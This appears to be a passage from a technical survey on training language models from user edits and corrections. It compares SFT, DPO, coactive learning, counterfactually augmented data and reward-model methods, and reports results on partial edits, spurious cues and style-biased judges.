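The gold solution can come from a model instead of a person. Ye and colleagues sampled up to 32 solutions per problem from a teacher that could read the diagram's description, and kept the first with the right final answer. This takes little human effort, but they had to discard about 300 of some 2,100 problems because no sample reached the right answer, and a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *SteerDistill* (2026) has a similar limit when training agents. Its teacher compares a failed run with a successful one and guides the student to redo the faulty turn,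 so failed runs without a successful reference go uncorrected.

ROSD uses the model's own correct solutions instead of outside ones, so it needs at least one correct attempt among the eight it samples for each problem. It therefore can't be used on the problems for which Yang and colleagues designed their method. Lyu and colleagues rely on a teacher about ten times the student's size. A reference solution is harder to obtain for a hard problem, but a team can use it to correct every failed attempt at that problem, even if the attempts fail in different places.

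## When an edit improves a response but stops short of the best one

An edited email can't be checked against a right answer the way a math solution can, and the person editing it usually stops once it is good enough to send. Paid editors tend to stay close to the draft they are given. Users of a writing assistant have even less reason to go further, because they are trying to finish their own work rather than produce training data, so they fix only what bothers them most.

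The targeted edit of the sunlight answer, for example, gives the right time but keeps the empty compliment and still puts the conclusion last. Using it as an SFT target trains the model to reproduce both faults. A developer can avoid this by assuming only that the edit is better than the draft, but then has to work out what a good answer looks like from answers that aren't quite good.

### Learning from slightly better answers

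Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, showed that a system can in principle learn from edits that improve a response without making it the best one. In each round of coactive learning, the system receives a request $x_t$ and presents its best guess $y_t$, and the user returns a slightly better response $\bar{y}_t$. For example, if a search engine ranks four pages A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the system can infer that the user would have preferred B, D, A, C. The user doesn't have to find the best ranking, which may be much better than this one.

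The system scores a response by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. After each round, it updates the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$$

where φ is the list of features. Features that are stronger in the user's version gain weight, and features that are stronger in the draft lose it. Anything the two versions share cancels, so an update on the sunlight edit would neither reward nor penalise "Great question!".

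Shivaswamy and Joachims measure success by regret, the average gap in usefulness between what the system presented and the best possible response. They describe the quality of the feedback by α, the fraction of that gap that the user closes. If every correction closes at least α of the gap, then after *T* rounds

$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{2R\lVert w_* \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

Here *R* limits the size of the features and $w_*$ holds the weights that describe what the user really wants. The regret shrinks towards zero however small α is, and the algorithm doesn't need to know α. Weak feedback only slows learning, so corrections that close a tenth of the gap need 100 times as many rounds as perfect ones to get the same guarantee. Corrections that close less than α, or that make the response worse, add a term to the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve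 on the 1/√*T* rate in general.

The argument depends on the system always presenting its highest-scoring response. If the user finds a better one, the system must have scored it too low, so every real improvement shows that the weights are wrong. The bound also assumes that usefulness is a weighted sum of known features, which is a reasonable simplification for search rankings but not for essays.

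The researchers checked whether users' behaviour points to improvements, using data from 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google. Moving the results that a student clicked to the top of the list improved the ranking about 60 per cent of the time and made it worse about 10 per cent of the time. In most of the remaining cases the list didn't change, because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The pattern held even for students who saw Google's top ten results in reverse order.

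*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models. Its algorithm, CoRLL, pairs each draft with the user's improved version and takes DPO steps on these pairs as feedback arrives. The paper extends the regret bound to any method of learning from pairs, but for a neural network the bound depends on how well that method learns, which has no simple formula.

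Tucker and colleagues simulated their users. In one version, an "expert" model rewrote only the end of each draft. A 7-billion-parameter model still learned to write better summaries when the expert changed just the last five tokens. The researchers expect real edits to be more informative, since people change the worst words rather than simply the last ones.

In another version, the expert wrote several new responses and the simulator returned one that was only slightly better than the draft. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent after training on choices between two of the model's own responses. Some of that lead may come from the expert's writing style, since the expert wrote all the preferred responses. The win rate hardly changed when the simulator was allowed to return responses worse than the draft,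 even though the worse response was then marked as preferred in more than 35 per cent of the pairs late in training.

### Inferring the preference behind an edit

A system can also use an edit to infer what the user wants, without changing the model's weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the draft and the user's version and had it describe the preference behind the changes, such as "bullet points, brief". Their method, CIPHER, stores each description with the request. For a new request, it finds the most similar past requests, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt.

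GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each kind of document, such as a question-and-answer format for film reviews and a short, informal style for emails about personal problems. The assistant didn't know which kind of document it had. Gao and colleagues measured success by the total edit distance, in tokens, of the user's remaining edits over 200 requests.

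| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One inferred preference for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Assistant given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73 per cent for emails, but still left four to five times as much editing as an assistant that knew the true preference. For summaries, assuming a single preference across all documents was worse than not learning at all, presumably because a style that suits film reviews is wrong for most other documents.

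Gao and colleagues also had three people edit a mixture of summaries to fit a stated preference. The editors left 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 per cent of those from the assistant that knew the preference.

If the user changes very little, CIPHER treats the preference description it used as correct and stores it again. This is sensible with a simulated user who checks every draft against the full preference. But a person in a hurry may change very little in a draft they dislike, and CIPHER would then store the wrong preference as correct.

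### A model of how users edit

Misra and colleagues took over these two writing tasks and analysed how incomplete edits affect SFT, preference training and training on edit distance as a cost. They describe the user by a probability $q(y' \mid x, y)$, the chance that the user turns draft *y* into *y′*. The cost of a draft, $c(x, y)$, is the average edit distance between the draft and what the user turns it into. The ideal model keeps this cost low without moving too far from the reference model that wrote the drafts:

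$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

A larger β keeps it closer to the reference model.

Their main assumption, the balance equation, connects the user's edits to this ideal:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the ideal model is 99 times as likely to write the sunlight answer with "minutes" as with "seconds". Then users who see "seconds" must be 99 times as likely to change it to "minutes" as users who see "minutes" are to change it to "seconds". Users can make bad edits, as long as good ones are more likely by the same factor.

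The balance equation provides a justification for DPO, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. In that model, each response has a score, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. In a log of edits, a given pair can arise in two ways. Either the model wrote *y* and the user changed it to *y′*, or the model wrote *y′* and the user changed it to *y*. The probability of the first is

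$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, q(y \mid y')}$$

leaving out *x* for brevity. The balance equation replaces the ratio of the two *q* terms with a ratio of ideal probabilities. Substituting the formula for $\pi_*$ then cancels the reference probabilities, which leaves

$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

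This is the Bradley–Terry model, with a lower cost meaning a higher score. (Misra and colleagues omit the division by β, but their definitions imply it.) DPO is therefore reasonable here even though the two responses aren't independent samples from the model. The derivation doesn't require *y′* to be a good response.

### Why more edits don't rescue imitation

SFT needs something stronger from users. Misra and colleagues assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability γ of turning it into the single best response. Write $q \circ \pi$ for the texts that result when users edit the drafts of a model π. The contraction lemma then states that

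$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_* \rVert \le (1 - \gamma)\, \lVert \pi - \pi_* \rVert$$

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of responses. Editing the ideal model's output doesn't change the overall mix of responses. For any other model, a share γ of the edits produces the best response regardless of the draft, which removes that share of the distance. At most a quarter of the distance remains after editing if γ is 0.75, but up to 90 per cent can remain if γ is 0.1.

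SFT trains the model to write what users' edits produce. Even with unlimited data it reaches the edited texts and not the ideal, so the theorem for SFT includes an error of roughly

$$(1 - \gamma) \times (\text{distance between the reference model and the ideal})$$

The error shrinks only if users' edits get closer to the best response or the original model is better. Collecting more edits of the same drafts doesn't reduce it.

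Collecting edits of new drafts does help. In an appendix, Misra and colleagues analyse a cycle in which the developer trains on one batch of edits, deploys the new model, and trains again on edits of its drafts. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most 1 − γ. If γ is 0.1, it would take 22 rounds to cut the distance to a tenth, and under their analysis each round needs more edits than the one before. They don't test this method in their experiments.

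The theorem for DPO has no γ, so with enough pairs DPO can get as close to the ideal as the developer likes, provided the balance equation holds. But it can need a very large number of pairs, depending on how well the logged drafts and edits cover the responses the trained model might write. Learning from costs doesn't need the balance equation. It works best when the cost is a simple function of the response and the reference model already writes some good responses.

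The lemma can understate what small edits achieve because of its condition on γ. A user who only ever fixes one fault can't turn a draft with three faults into the best response. For that user γ is zero, and the lemma doesn't guarantee that editing brings the model any closer to the ideal. In practice the edited drafts would still be better, and three rounds of editing might fix everything.

### Strong and weak users

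To test the theory, Misra and colleagues had Qwen3 32B play two kinds of user. The strong user edited a draft to satisfy every item in the hidden preference, while the weak user addressed only some of the items, such as "second person narrative" and "brief". Neither would edit a perfect response, but the weak user takes longer to reach one.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. They then tested it on 200 new requests, always with the strong user, and repeated this with three random seeds. The table shows the remaining edit distance divided by the length of the model's response, so 0.5 means one edit for every two words. The column headings give the user who supplied the training edits.

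| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, the SFT results matched the theory's predictions. SFT reduced editing by almost half when trained on the strong user's edits and barely reduced it when trained on the weak user's, though the weak user's result varied a lot between seeds. DPO did better than SFT with the weak user's edits. With the strong user's edits, DPO resulted in more editing than no training, which the theory doesn't explain.

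The cause may be the training rather than the edits. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the 1,000-token limit, producing text a user would have to delete. The researchers therefore cut off every method's output once it began to repeat a stretch of 200 characters. DPO can be unstable on pairs that share much of their text, and adding an SFT term is a known remedy. The combined loss may have done so well on summaries as much because its SFT term stabilized training as because it uses two kinds of feedback.

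The methods ranked differently on the emails. DPO did best with the weak user's edits and tied with the combined loss for the best result with the strong user's. SFT did almost as well with the weak user's edits as with the strong user's, and the difference between 0.42 and 0.45 is within the variation between seeds. With the weak user's edits, the combined loss did no better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect that the combined loss is sensitive to the weight on the SFT term, which they chose by how well the model predicted 200 held-out edits. If those edits also came from the weak user, this test would have favoured a model that predicted unfinished text well.

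When the tests were repeated with Llama 3.3 70B as the user, DPO still did better than SFT on emails after training on the weak user's edits (0.30 against 0.39). On summaries, DPO's lead disappeared (0.78 against 0.77). The evidence for treating partial edits as comparisons is therefore fairly consistent for emails but mixed for summaries.

Choosing among the trained models while they are in use was meant to protect against a bad choice of method. In the first set of tests, it stayed within about 0.16 of the best method, but so did the combined loss, which also had the lower edit cost in three of the four columns.

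All of these users were language models following a written list of preferences. Real users don't ignore faults at random, and may miss the same kind every time, for instance because they don't know enough to notice it. If a weak user corrects a different subset of faults in each session, the training data as a whole will eventually contain the full preference, but if a user never checks dates, the data from that user will contain no corrections to them.

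### What edit distance doesn't measure

Both sets of experiments use edit distance to evaluate the finished system, which gives the same weight to a changed fact as to a changed comma. The hidden preferences were all about style and format, so a model could score very well in these tests while getting facts wrong.

Researchers also use edit distance where facts matter more, such as in AI-drafted replies to patients. Studies of these replies commonly report it along with message length, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

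Partial correction makes edit cost an even less reliable measure. Misra and colleagues define an ideal response as one the user would leave unedited. If users overlook an error, responses that contain it have a low edit cost, and the ideal model will keep producing them. The balance equation can hold perfectly for such users, and DPO would then converge on responses with the uncorrected error. Edit cost can fall because the drafts are improving, or because people have started to send them without reading them closely.

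### Complete answers and missing information

An independent gold response avoids partial correction because its writer doesn't start from a flawed draft. But it doesn't show what was wrong with the model's draft, and the developer has to pay someone to write it, whereas users edit drafts anyway.

A complete answer can also be a flawed training target if the writer knew things the model didn't. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in medical notes, where a doctor may add a test result or a remark from a conversation that the software never received. They examined 30,000 visits with AI-drafted notes and estimated that more than 45 per cent of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's inputs didn't support. Imitating these edits could teach a model to invent test results.

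The real notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues simulated edits on public hospital records for their training experiments. Three small models drafted discharge summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the content and style of the clinicians' summaries. SFT on the edited versions made all three models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the records. For Qwen 2.5 7B, an automatic accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

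Jeong and colleagues addressed this by making the edits less complete. They had GPT-5.5 check each change against the patient's earlier records and undo those without support. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement and largely preserved accuracy. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all the edits. When the model was trained on the filtered edits instead, its summaries were at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases.

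The filter isn't precise, since it agreed with clinicians on only about 78 per cent of the changes they checked for one of the models. Missing records may also have made some valid additions look unsupported. Training on the clinicians' summaries, which are independent gold responses, produced a similar loss of accuracy. Treating the edits as preferences probably wouldn't solve the problem either, because a version with an unsupported test result would still be the preferred one in its pair.

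## Whether small edits teach the intended distinction or a superficial cue

Preference training can reward any feature that distinguishes the preferred response, even an irrelevant one. The argument for small edits is that they leave few irrelevant differences to reward. Only the word "minutes" can explain why the targeted edit of the sunlight answer is better than the original.

But a single pair fits many rules. "Give the correct travel time" fits the sunlight pair, and so do "answer in minutes" and "avoid the word *seconds*". More pairs can rule these out, provided that the editor's changes have nothing else in common. Suppose that an editor adds "approximately" whenever she corrects a number. For a reward model that adds up weighted features, the corrected response's lead over the draft is then the same sum in every pair:

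$$\Delta = w_{\text{correct number}} + w_{\text{approximately}}$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so training that starts with both at zero raises them equally. The model therefore rewards a superficial cue along with the intended distinction.

The text an editor leaves unchanged can also affect what the model learns. If she corrects numbers but never dates, her pairs give the model no evidence that dates matter.

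The best-studied test of both problems comes from text classification. It uses counterfactually augmented data, which consists of existing examples edited just enough to flip the correct label. The evidence applies to corrective feedback only by analogy, because these edits change a classifier's inputs and feedback changes a model's outputs.

### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a score from 3 stars to 8, and another inserted "supposed to be" before "fantastic".

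A simple classifier trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism, although both words only describe a genre. A revised horror review still contains "horror" but has the opposite label, so the word no longer predicts the label when training includes both versions.

The table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals plus their revisions. The linear classifier uses word counts, while BERT is a pretrained language model. The last three columns show the classifiers' results on other kinds of text.

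| Classifier and training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Amazon products | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| Linear, originals and revisions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, originals and revisions | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The gains on revised reviews are the largest, but they are partly due to familiarity, since the same pool of workers revised both the training and the test reviews. The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence that the edits teach the intended distinction. BERT gained about four to five points on each and lost less than two points on the original reviews.

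Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation of why classifiers use irrelevant words at all. In their linear model, a relevant feature determines the label, and an irrelevant one merely shares a common cause with it. A classifier that measures the relevant feature perfectly gives the irrelevant one no weight. If the measurement has noise of variance *s*, and every other variance and coefficient is 1, the weights become

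$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{3}{3+2s} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{s}{3+2s}$$

With *s* at 1.5, the irrelevant feature gets a weight of 0.25, half that of the relevant one. A network trained on limited data represents sentiment imperfectly, and this error acts like noise, so genre words improve its predictions. Changing the sentiment while keeping the genre fixed removes the correlation between the two, so the genre words no longer help.

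To test whether editors had found the relevant words, the researchers replaced words in the original reviews with random ones before training. Replacing all the words editors had changed lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. For BERT on Yelp, replacing the other words lowered accuracy less than half as much as replacing the edited ones. Words picked out by automatic methods, such as the classifier's attention scores, showed no such pattern.

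Human editors also did better than the automatic systems of the time. BERT reached 83.3 per cent on Amazon reviews after training with human revisions, and between 61.8 and 78.4 per cent with revisions by four programs designed to flip sentiment. Training on the same number of unedited reviews gave 80.0 per cent, higher than with any of the four programs' revisions.

The human revisions carried traces of editing. In the 2019 study, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The words editors inserted most often to make a review positive included "great", "best" and "amazing". Editors varied more in where they made changes, and the positions that two editors changed in the same review overlapped by only about a quarter.

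These traces did little harm because a revised review was as likely to be negative as positive, so signs of editing didn't predict the label. But in corrective feedback, the edited response is nearly always the preferred one, so any recognisable sign of editing also predicts the preference. In HelpSteer3, for instance, edited programming answers grew longer, probably because editors added comments. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to reward comments whether or not the code works.

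### Sentence pairs and the word "not"

The results were less favourable for natural language inference, in which a model labels a hypothesis as following from a premise, contradicting it, or neither. Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit either the premise or the hypothesis to change the label. Training on these edits made BERT much better at judging other edited pairs, but the researchers didn't test it on text from a different source.

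Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether adding edited examples helps a model generalize. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on 1,700 original examples, on 8,300 examples made up of those originals and edits of them, and on 8,300 unedited examples. The original data describes everyday scenes, while the test set, MNLI, draws its premises from ten varied sources.

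Adding the edits improved results over the 1,700 originals alone, but 8,300 unedited examples worked just as well. One likely reason is that the edited set was less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the unedited set, because each edit repeats most of an existing sentence. If an edit costs about as much as a new example, a team therefore gains nothing by editing.

The edited data gave worse results than either alternative on one test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase adds a negation without changing the meaning, and models trained on this kind of data tend to treat negations as a sign of contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened this tendency. Inserting "no" or "not" is an easy way to make a true statement false, and "no" was one of the words editors most often inserted into hypotheses for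 this purpose.

### When editors change only some of what matters

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows how both sets of results could be right. The paper's model has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two groups of features. The relevant features cluster around $y\mu_r$ and the spurious ones around $y\mu_s$, so both predict the label in training. In the test data, the spurious features are random.

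An ideal edit changes the relevant features to fit the opposite label and leaves the spurious ones alone. Each spurious value then appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label. But an editor may change only some of the relevant features, such as the verbs but never the numbers. The unchanged numbers then also appear once with each label, so the data makes them look as irrelevant as the spurious features.

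Suppose that the noise has variance 1 and that $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1. Let *m* be the squared length of $\mu_{r_1}$, which is the edited features' share of the relevant signal. With unlimited data, linear regression learns these weights:

| Training data | Weights on $r_1$ | Weights on $r_2$ | Weights on spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | $\mu_{r_1}/3$ | $\mu_{r_2}/3$ | $\mu_s/3$ |
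| Complete edits | $\mu_{r_1}/2$ | $\mu_{r_2}/2$ | 0 |
| Incomplete edits | $\mu_{r_1}/(1+m)$ | 0 | 0 |

Complete edits recover the ideal classifier. Incomplete edits remove the spurious features too, but at the cost of part of the real signal. Joshi and He's proposition is that incomplete edits do worse than no edits at all if

$$m < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

On this account, editors would have to cover more than three-quarters of the relevant signal for their edits to help. The paper's own definitions appear to give a lower threshold, *m* = 0.5. The expected squared difference from the ideal classifier's output is 1/6 without edits and (1 − *m*)/(2(1 + *m*)) with incomplete edits, and the two are equal at that value. Whichever threshold is right, edits that cover only a small part of the signal do more harm than good.

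Joshi and He then sorted real edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 originals and 700 edits, and tested it on every type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 unedited examples.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers and quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
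| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions gave the highest accuracy on insertions but lowered accuracy on negation edits to 55.0 per cent, from 69.3 per cent without edited data. Training on phrase swaps generalised best to other types of edit, presumably because phrase swaps are a broad category that overlaps with the others.

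Training on small edits doesn't always do this damage. On yes/no reading questions, training on word swaps improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. The edits made up only about 7 per cent of that training set, so the model still trained on thousands of ordinary questions in which every relevant feature could predict the answer.

Several other results are consistent with a gap in coverage. When Joshi and He kept the number of sentence pairs fixed but included more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose. Training on edited data worked better than training on unedited data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples, which suggests that further edits mostly repeated types already in the set. Edits made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy on MNLI but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0 per cent. A stronger model may already learn from ordinary examples what the edits were supposed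 to teach.

The edits also strengthened existing cues. A larger share of hypotheses with a negation were contradictions in the edited data than in the original. Models trained on the edited data had an accuracy of 49.6 per cent on Huang and colleagues' negation test, against 57.5 per cent for those trained on unedited data. Another known cue is word overlap, where a model predicts that a hypothesis follows from the premise because it repeats the premise's words. The edited data was also more skewed on this cue. It is unclear whether this affected the models, since those trained on either dataset scored below 10 per cent on a test designed to detect reliance on word overlap.

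Gaps in what editors change may do less harm in preference training than in classification. A classifier is trained on examples where the unedited features appear with both labels, so it learns that they don't matter. In a preference pair, the features that both responses share cancel out, so training doesn't change a linear reward model's weights on them. If an editor never checked dates, such a model would learn nothing about dates from the edits but would keep what it already knew. Neural networks aren't linear, and updating one feature can disturb others, so this is only a reason to expect less harm.

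Superficial cues don't get the same relief. A habit like adding "approximately" makes the two responses differ, and preference training rewards it directly.

### More varied edits and larger ones

One way to keep editors from repeating themselves is to prompt them with different material. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) built a model that searches millions of sentences for ones that resemble a given example but would have the opposite label. A program extracts the content words from these sentences, and GPT-3 uses them as suggestions when editing the original example.

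In one example, the premise is that someone's taxes are 135 and the hypothesis is "My taxes are $135". On its own, GPT-3 negated the hypothesis as "My taxes are not $135". When given words from a retrieved sentence about an expensive computer, it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135", which changes the amount instead of adding the usual "not".

The table compares four ways of training a sentiment classifier. The last column uses film reviews that people had edited to flip the sentiment.

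| Training data | Tweets | Short film reviews | Yelp | Human-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| With human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| With edits by GPT-3 alone | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| With CORE edits | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

CORE did best on tweets and short reviews, while GPT-3 alone did slightly better on Yelp. Human edits stayed ahead only on reviews edited in the same way. Dixit and colleagues trained CORE's search model on those human edits, so CORE extends human editing more than it replaces it.

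*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) writes new sentences instead of making minimal edits. The method keeps the things a review mentions, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and has a language model trained only on reviews of the opposite sentiment write a new sentence around them. One version begins with the original's first word, and another begins with its longest neutral opening.

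A larger change can help, as one positive game review shows. The reviewer writes, "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it", but can't wait to buy the game for another console. An automatic minimal edit changes "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which leaves the review positive. The looser method keeps the opening but ends by saying the writer can't recommend the game, which makes the review negative.

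In sentiment tests, these looser edits matched or beat automatic minimal edits in every test, and beat human minimal edits on most reviews from other domains. Human minimal edits did better on test reviews that people had edited. Howard and colleagues also found that the new sentences still needed to be fairly similar to the originals. These results favour something like a cumulative rewrite over either a minimal edit or a full rewrite, but they come from a task in which a few strong words usually determine the label.

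### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

Variety makes it less likely that all the edits share one habit. Another approach is to show the model directly that some differences don't matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward models with Crome, a method that combines edited pairs with ties.

To make the edited pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies five attributes that affect answer quality, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites existing answers one attribute at a time, improving answers that lost their original comparison and worsening those that won. It is told to change nothing else, but some other features change anyway. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models added formality or removed HTML tags when asked to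 change something else.

The tie pairs deal with these side effects. Crome takes two answers to the same question and attaches them to an unrelated one. If the question is now about baking bread, the right and wrong sunlight answers are equally useless, and the label is a tie. The loss for all the pairs together is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

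where Δ is the difference between the two answers' scores. The tie term is smallest when Δ is zero. For the editor who adds "approximately", the tie pairs push the weight on that word towards zero, since the accuracy of the travel time no longer matters to the question. The preference pairs then have to give all the credit to the correct number.

This works only if the model treats style the same way in relevant and irrelevant answers. It could instead learn to ignore style in irrelevant answers and keep rewarding it in relevant ones.

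The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback, with and without the extra pairs. They also compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that adds a similar number of pairs by taking unedited answers from other questions. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, and reWordBench repeats the test after changes that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrases, typos and irrelevant text. The table gives percentages for a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two answers at a time.

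| Training data | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6 | 81.2 | 77.5 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 72.7 |

Crome did slightly worse on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, its training source, and much better elsewhere, as expected if the ordinary reward model had been using cues that work only in that dataset. Crome's gain over RRM on RewardBench was smaller when the reward model scored each answer separately, at 2.0 points instead of 5.3. That version did 3.3 points worse than RRM on the hardest chat questions.

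Part of the improvement comes from the knowledge of the model that makes the edits. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, made them, the lead over RRM on RewardBench fell by half, to 2.6 points.

Reward models trained on edited pairs alone did worse than those trained on edited pairs plus any kind of tie (a pair labeled as equally good) that the researchers tried. Ties that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting a losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the losing answer's style. Edits that targeted a single attribute therefore still left superficial cues for a reward model to learn, and the ties removed some of them.

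Srivastava and colleagues used the reward models to choose among several answers, but didn't train a language model against them. When each reward model chose from 16 answers, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better 41 per cent of the time and RRM's better 20 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test because it pushes a model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

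### Judges that overlook the correction

Language models that judge answers, as GPT-4 did in that comparison, may themselves follow superficial cues. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting one small error in each of several good answers, mostly about programming and mathematics. For example, they swapped a cause with its effect or deleted a crucial condition from a database command. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge, chose the original over the damaged copy 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

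Gemini 3 Flash then revised the damaged answers, both with and without feedback that explained the fix. It fixed the error 95.6 per cent of the time with feedback and 86.3 per cent of the time without it. Yet the judge preferred the revision without feedback in 37.8 per cent of comparisons and the one with feedback in 27.2 per cent.

In many of those comparisons both revisions had fixed the error, so the judge could reasonably choose between them on other grounds. The researchers therefore looked only at the 205 cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the error and the other hadn't. The judge chose the corrected answer in just 54.6 per cent of them. The rate was 80.8 per cent when the much smaller Qwen3-8B had made the revisions. On complaints from real conversations, the figures were 34 per cent for Gemini's revisions and 54 per cent for Qwen's.

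Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards style. Revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of changes to tone, length and formatting, while those made with feedback contained more changes of substance. But the researchers had selected cases where only the revision with feedback made the substantive fix, so the selection partly accounts for the difference in substance.

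The judge may have failed to detect the error. In a related test, Gemini 3 Flash picked the corrected answer 87.7 per cent of the time for errors it could fix without help, and 72.2 per cent for errors it could fix only with feedback. A judge that can't detect an error can only rely on style and other visible differences, so both explanations may be true. The results from real conversations are also less certain, because an automatic check that agreed only weakly with human annotators decided which revisions had resolved the complaint.

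In these results, the judge almost never missed an error when two answers were otherwise the same, but often missed one when they also differed in other ways. This supports small edits in one respect, since a developer who uses a model to label preference pairs should get more accurate labels when the two answers in each pair differ very little.

If training on edits teaches a model to fix errors without polishing its style, a judge biased towards style may undervalue the result. CLAIR's revisions did better on questions with known answers than on AlpacaEval, where a language model is the judge. Such a bias could explain some of that difference, but nobody has tested this.

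### The same test for gold responses

In Joshi and He's model, pairs with an independently written gold response are closest to the unedited data, where every feature that correlates with the label gets some weight. A model trained on such pairs can learn about dates as well as numbers, since a good writer gets both right, but it can also learn the writer's sentence length and heading style.

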